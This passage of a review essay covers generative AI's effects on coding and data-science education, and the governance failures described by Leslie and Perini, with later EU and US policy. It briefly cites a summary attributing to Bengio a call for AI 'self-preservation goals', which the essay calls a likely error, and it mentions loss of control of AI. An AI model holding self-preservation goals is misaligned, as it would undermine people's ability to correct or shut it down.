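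That is impressive, but developers with a target to meet can split one change into two, and a firm reverses only the faulty changes that somebody notices. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A rough calculation shows how so much extra code can lead to so few extra releases. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The remaining 64% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the old time, and a team can release about 30% more. The true shares are surely different, but any step that AI doesn't speed up will limit the overall gain.

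If Agrawal and colleagues are right, the skills needed for those slower steps, such as reviewing code and working out what users want, should now command higher pay. This is plausible, but counts of pull requests and releases can't confirm it. The downloads also suggest that programmers, like cab drivers in a town that doesn't want many more rides, may gain little from extra software because few people use it.

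### Research and the training of data scientists

Researchers face a similar bottleneck in checking and reviewing one another's work. Journal editors were still discussing the norms of academic publishing, one of the special issue's original concerns, at a statistics conference in August 2026. The panel included editors from *Statistics in Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of the panel, generative AI became an ordinary scholarly tool before journals and universities had agreed on stable rules for it.

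According to the same account, authors find it harder to document what AI contributed when it helped with ideas, literature searches, code or statistical analysis. An author can easily report that ChatGPT polished an abstract, but it is much harder to say how far a hypothesis that emerged from a long exchange with a chatbot is the author's own. Journals that only ask whether authors used AI will learn less and less, since nearly everyone will soon answer yes.

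Tu, Zou and colleagues (2024) published *What Should Data Science Education Do With Large Language Models?* in HDSR's regular January 2024 issue, four months before the special issue. They argued that data scientists would spend less time writing code, cleaning data and running standard analyses, and more time assessing and managing analyses done by AI. They compared this change to a software engineer becoming a product manager. They said teachers should therefore give more weight to critical thinking, creativity and programming with AI, and could also use LLMs as personal tutors.

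The evidence on programmers mostly supports them. Code has become easier to produce more quickly than finished software has, so it is worth training people to judge which code to keep. Meng's heatwave example would make a good exercise, because a student could use a program to analyse the death counts without error and still fail to ask what the dates meant.

People often learn to judge work by doing it, so a student who starts as a manager lacks the practice that a product manager who used to be an engineer has had.

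In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

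The result favours having students first clean and analyse a few small data sets themselves, with an AI tutor that gives hints, and only then supervise an AI that does the whole analysis. Teachers could plant errors in some of the AI's analyses and grade students on how many they find. The result may not carry over to data science, though, because it comes from school mathematics, and an exam without AI may not resemble a job with it.

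## Contributions on governance and harm to society

Teachers and journal editors can set some of their own rules for generative AI, but legislators, regulators and courts make most decisions about what companies may train a model on and who pays when a chatbot causes harm. Leslie and Perini argue in their special issue paper that these authorities were unready when ChatGPT arrived.

Leslie and Perini use "crisis" in their title to mean that public concern about generative AI was growing while governments had no effective rules for the hazards that worried people. The lack of effective rules is surprising at first, because governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had already put a lot of work into standards and policies for responsible AI. Leslie and Perini argue that governments lacked much of what they needed to manage a major new technology, and that generative AI then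 created risks on a new scale.

### What governments lacked

According to Leslie and Perini, authorities were failing to enforce existing laws, including those on data protection and intellectual property. Both matter for LLMs because developers copy huge numbers of web pages, many of which are copyrighted or contain personal details. Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, counted more than a dozen American copyright cases about AI in 2023, several times as many as in the previous three years combined.

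There was some enforcement, though it was patchy. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. The authority needed no new AI law to do this. American courts were slower. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, years after the copying.

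Regulators also had too little expertise in AI. This was a bigger problem in Britain because its approach relied on existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, describes how the government told them to take a light-touch approach and regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Regulators of medicine, finance and broadcasting therefore each had to understand foundation models. In February 2024 the government promised £10 million to help them prepare, compared with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive had said it cost to train GPT-4 alone.

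Leslie and Perini argue that the process of writing standards for trustworthy AI is undemocratic. A law may require a hiring system to be accurate and leave the details to a technical standard. In the EU, committees at the private bodies CEN and CENELEC write many such standards, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official one. Charities and trade unions can take part, but a large company can much more easily send an expert to years of meetings.

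The last item is evasion through "ethics washing" and state-assisted deregulation. Ethics washing means publishing ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. It is hard to prove, because a company that wants regulation and one that wants to delay it can publish the same statement. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* makes a similar point about an open letter whose signatories included executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The letter called for guardrails but gave nobody a specific obligation. Accepting duties that others can enforce is better evidence of a company's intentions than signing a statement.

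### Larger models and wider use

Leslie and Perini distinguish model scaling, which makes models larger by adding data, parameters and computing power, from industrial scaling, which puts models quickly into commercial products that very many people use.

Researchers often estimate the computing needed to train an LLM as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Doubling both the model and the text therefore takes about four times as much computing, which is one reason costs rose so fast. The text also becomes too long for anyone to inspect. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading day and night more than 80,000 years.

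Leslie and Perini also worry that large models are too complex to understand and that they develop abilities nobody planned. Researchers disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This helps explain the jump, but it should not reassure a regulator much, because someone planning a cyberattack also needs every step to work.

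Industrial scaling exposes far more people to a model's faults and lets far more people misuse it. Fake nude pictures are a good example from after the paper. In 2019, an app called DeepNude could already make them from photographs of women. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to make similar pictures, sometimes of children. Better models helped, but it mattered more that hundreds of millions of people had the tool inside an app they already used.

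A few large companies controlled the data, computing power and skills needed to build foundation models. Leslie and Perini argue that these companies' commercial aims rushed the whole process, and that the growth of models and the concentration of the market reinforced each other. Larger models cost more, so fewer companies could afford to build them, and those that could gained more power over the market. Chinese developers have since released strong models that anyone can download, so control over the use of models has spread somewhat, but few organisations can afford to train one of the best.

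Training data is an example of how weak government and rapid growth combine. A company collects more text than anyone can read and has the only full records of it, so an author can't easily find out whether her books are included, and a regulator without specialists can't check either. By the time a court orders the company to open its records, millions of people may rely on products that use the model. Removing one book's influence from a trained model is very difficult, and withdrawing the model would affect every user, so enforcing the law early would have been easier for nearly everyone.

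### The Policy Forum

The special issue's Policy Forum brought in people who wanted governments to start in different places. At its launch in June 2024, Leslie and Perini appeared with their Turing Institute colleague Smera Jayadeva and six outside speakers, whom Queen Mary University of London lists:

- Yoshua Bengio
- Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, an American research institute
- Jean Louis Fendji of AfroLeadership in Cameroon
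- Shmyla Khan, formerly of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation
- Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, a British consultancy
- Nicola Solomon, chair of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance

Bengio called for treaties to ensure that companies develop only safe systems, and for better ways to design safe systems and detect unsafe ones. (In the university's summary, he also discusses "the need for self-preservation goals for future AI". This is almost certainly a mistake, since he usually describes such goals as a danger.) Solomon wanted companies to disclose when they use creative work, obtain licences and pay for it. She also asked whether people really want machines to make art. According to Queen Mary University of London, Leslie thought the possible use of generative AI as a weapon needed immediate attention.

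The panel ended by calling for international cooperation, safety research and regulation in the public interest, and the university's accounts report no open disagreement. But the speakers' priorities would compete for the same officials' time. Bengio mainly wanted to prevent disasters from systems that did not yet exist, and Solomon was asking for payment for work that companies had already used.

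Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had invested heavily in AI's benefits and comparatively little in dealing with its risks, which included losing control of systems more capable than people. His special issue essay, a revision of that testimony, recommends national regulation, international agreements and publicly funded safety research. Some of the research would be classified, and would aim to build AI that protects people from criminals and from other AI systems out of human control. Bengio sensibly wants strong democratic oversight of powerful AI, whether companies or governments own it. But citizens can't easily oversee secret research, so his proposal could worsen the democratic deficit that Leslie and Perini describe.

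Singh and Jacob Metcalf had written *Scaling Up Mischief*, an HDSR paper on red-teaming. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. In an interview for Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*, Singh said the practice could create a false sense of safety, because more can go wrong than any team can test. Companies can also simply say they did it, since nobody has settled what it must include. He wanted companies to test their models and a regulator to judge the results, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. He also wanted courts to hear people who think the regulator was too friendly to the companies.

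The courts may be the hardest part to get right. Singh pointed out that judges often reject cases about harm that hasn't happened yet, such as an increased risk of identity fraud. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues later proposed, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), involving the public in more than tests of finished systems.

Fendji (2024), in *From Left Behind to Left Out*, wrote about people without an internet connection. Most of the forum's proposals would restrain companies whose products reach too many people too fast, so they would do little for people those products don't reach.

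### Statisticians on trust and regulation

HDSR published more on regulation that August, in a regular issue. *Large Language Models* (Banks, Bosone and colleagues, 2024), a panel discussion led by David Banks, covered how LLMs might develop, how trustworthy they are and how to regulate them. The panel included a researcher from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. It focused on the models and whether people can trust them, while Leslie and Perini were at least as concerned about the companies that own them, and would object to three companies controlling a model even if it never hallucinated.

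*Data Scientists Discuss AI Risks and Opportunities* (Banks, de Melo and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, records a second panel that Banks chaired. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin said governments should normally ban models that nobody can interpret from high-stakes decisions. She also wanted licences for large databases of faces and other biometric data, noting that governments inspect restaurants, which can harm far fewer people. Like Leslie and Perini, she worried about dominant companies, and she thought existing monopoly law could restrain them. Gerard de Melo preferred to regulate risky uses and leave the rest alone, and he thought the EU was broadly doing this. His approach suits the harms of industrial scaling better than those of model scaling, because a model can have a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen a use for it.

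Sam Gong of LinkedIn raised a mathematical difficulty. People define fairness in several ways, and an algorithm can't satisfy all of them at once. One of the proofs he cited, by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, rests on this equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag people who are likely to default on a loan. For each of two groups, PPV, the share of flagged people who would default, is 80%, and FNR, the share of defaulters the model misses, is 20%. If p, the share of a group who would default, is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, then FPR, the share of reliable borrowers the model wrongly flags, is 20% in the first group and only 5% in the second. Unless the model's predictions are perfect, the bank can equalise FPR only by making PPV or FNR unequal.

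Gong hoped that academics, companies and regulators could agree on which kind of fairness matters for each use. His example also strengthens Leslie and Perini's complaint about standards, because choosing between definitions of fairness is a political decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and a technical committee may make it with very few voters noticing.

### What governments did next

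The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

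This fits Leslie and Perini's diagnosis well. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet named the authorities to enforce the law. More than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. So weak regulators, slow standard-setting and pressure for deregulation all contributed, three years after the problems the paper describes.

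But the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual images of children and has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislators agreed on it within months of the Grok scandal, which suggests that governments can act quickly when the harm is obvious and few respectable companies would be hurt by the ban. Biased hiring software is harder to deal with, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what the software did.

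The United States chose voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

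The companies must therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum that the auditors should check. Singh raises the same problem about red-teaming. Still, using an outside auditor goes further than issuing a statement of principles, and the accord will be hard to dismiss as ethics washing if auditors can publish bad results and companies delay releases because of them. One advantage of the industry's concentration is that the government could reach most of the leading American developers by dealing with six companies.

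### Is "crisis" the right word?

Several of the weaknesses that Leslie and Perini describe are older than ChatGPT. Data protection authorities were understaffed before 2022, and large companies have long had an advantage in standard-setting. A referee of Banks's second panel thought people were exaggerating how new the problems were, and pointed to earlier trouble with algorithmic trading and military targeting. Banks replied that scale matters. Hiring a private investigator in the 1930s was expensive, he said, but the internet made invading privacy easy. He is right that lower costs can change a problem, but this doesn't show that the problem should be treated as an emergency.

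Calling the situation a "crisis" can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describe the downsides of extraordinary intervention and say that "getting our policy act together" matters for future technologies and for democracy too. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis. That crisis concerned threats to humanity's existence, not unenforced laws or corporate power. Leslie and Perini's cause may suffer if officials associate the word mainly with extinction.

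Early rules might also have been the wrong ones. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added these duties in 2023. If the EU had passed the draft quickly, the law would have been out of date almost immediately.

The rules they added to the Act presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, and training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it. But a developer can now make a small model much more capable by training it on a stronger model's answers, so the threshold is also a worse guide to risk than it was.

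The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the Act may be premature and could commit institutions to the wrong path. It also criticises governments for assuming they have time to adapt gradually, so it supports broader and more flexible rules rather than waiting. Reuel and Undheim's *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) likewise argues that governance should develop alongside the technology. The Commission can already revise the computing threshold without a new law, but every revision gives companies another chance to lobby, as the Digital Omnibus did.

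Existing law also covers more than people who talk of a crisis suggest. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, John Edwards, Britain's Information Commissioner, said that data protection law already regulates AI in practice. The Italian case supports him on personal data, but data protection law barely addresses copyright or market power.

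Most of what Leslie and Perini found is better described as a chronic shortage than as a crisis, which suggests more routine remedies, such as hiring specialists and paying for charities to join standards committees. The case for urgency depends mainly on which harms people can undo. A court can make a company pay an author several years late, but it can do little for someone once fake nude pictures of them have spread, and nobody could compensate the victims of the disasters Bengio fears.
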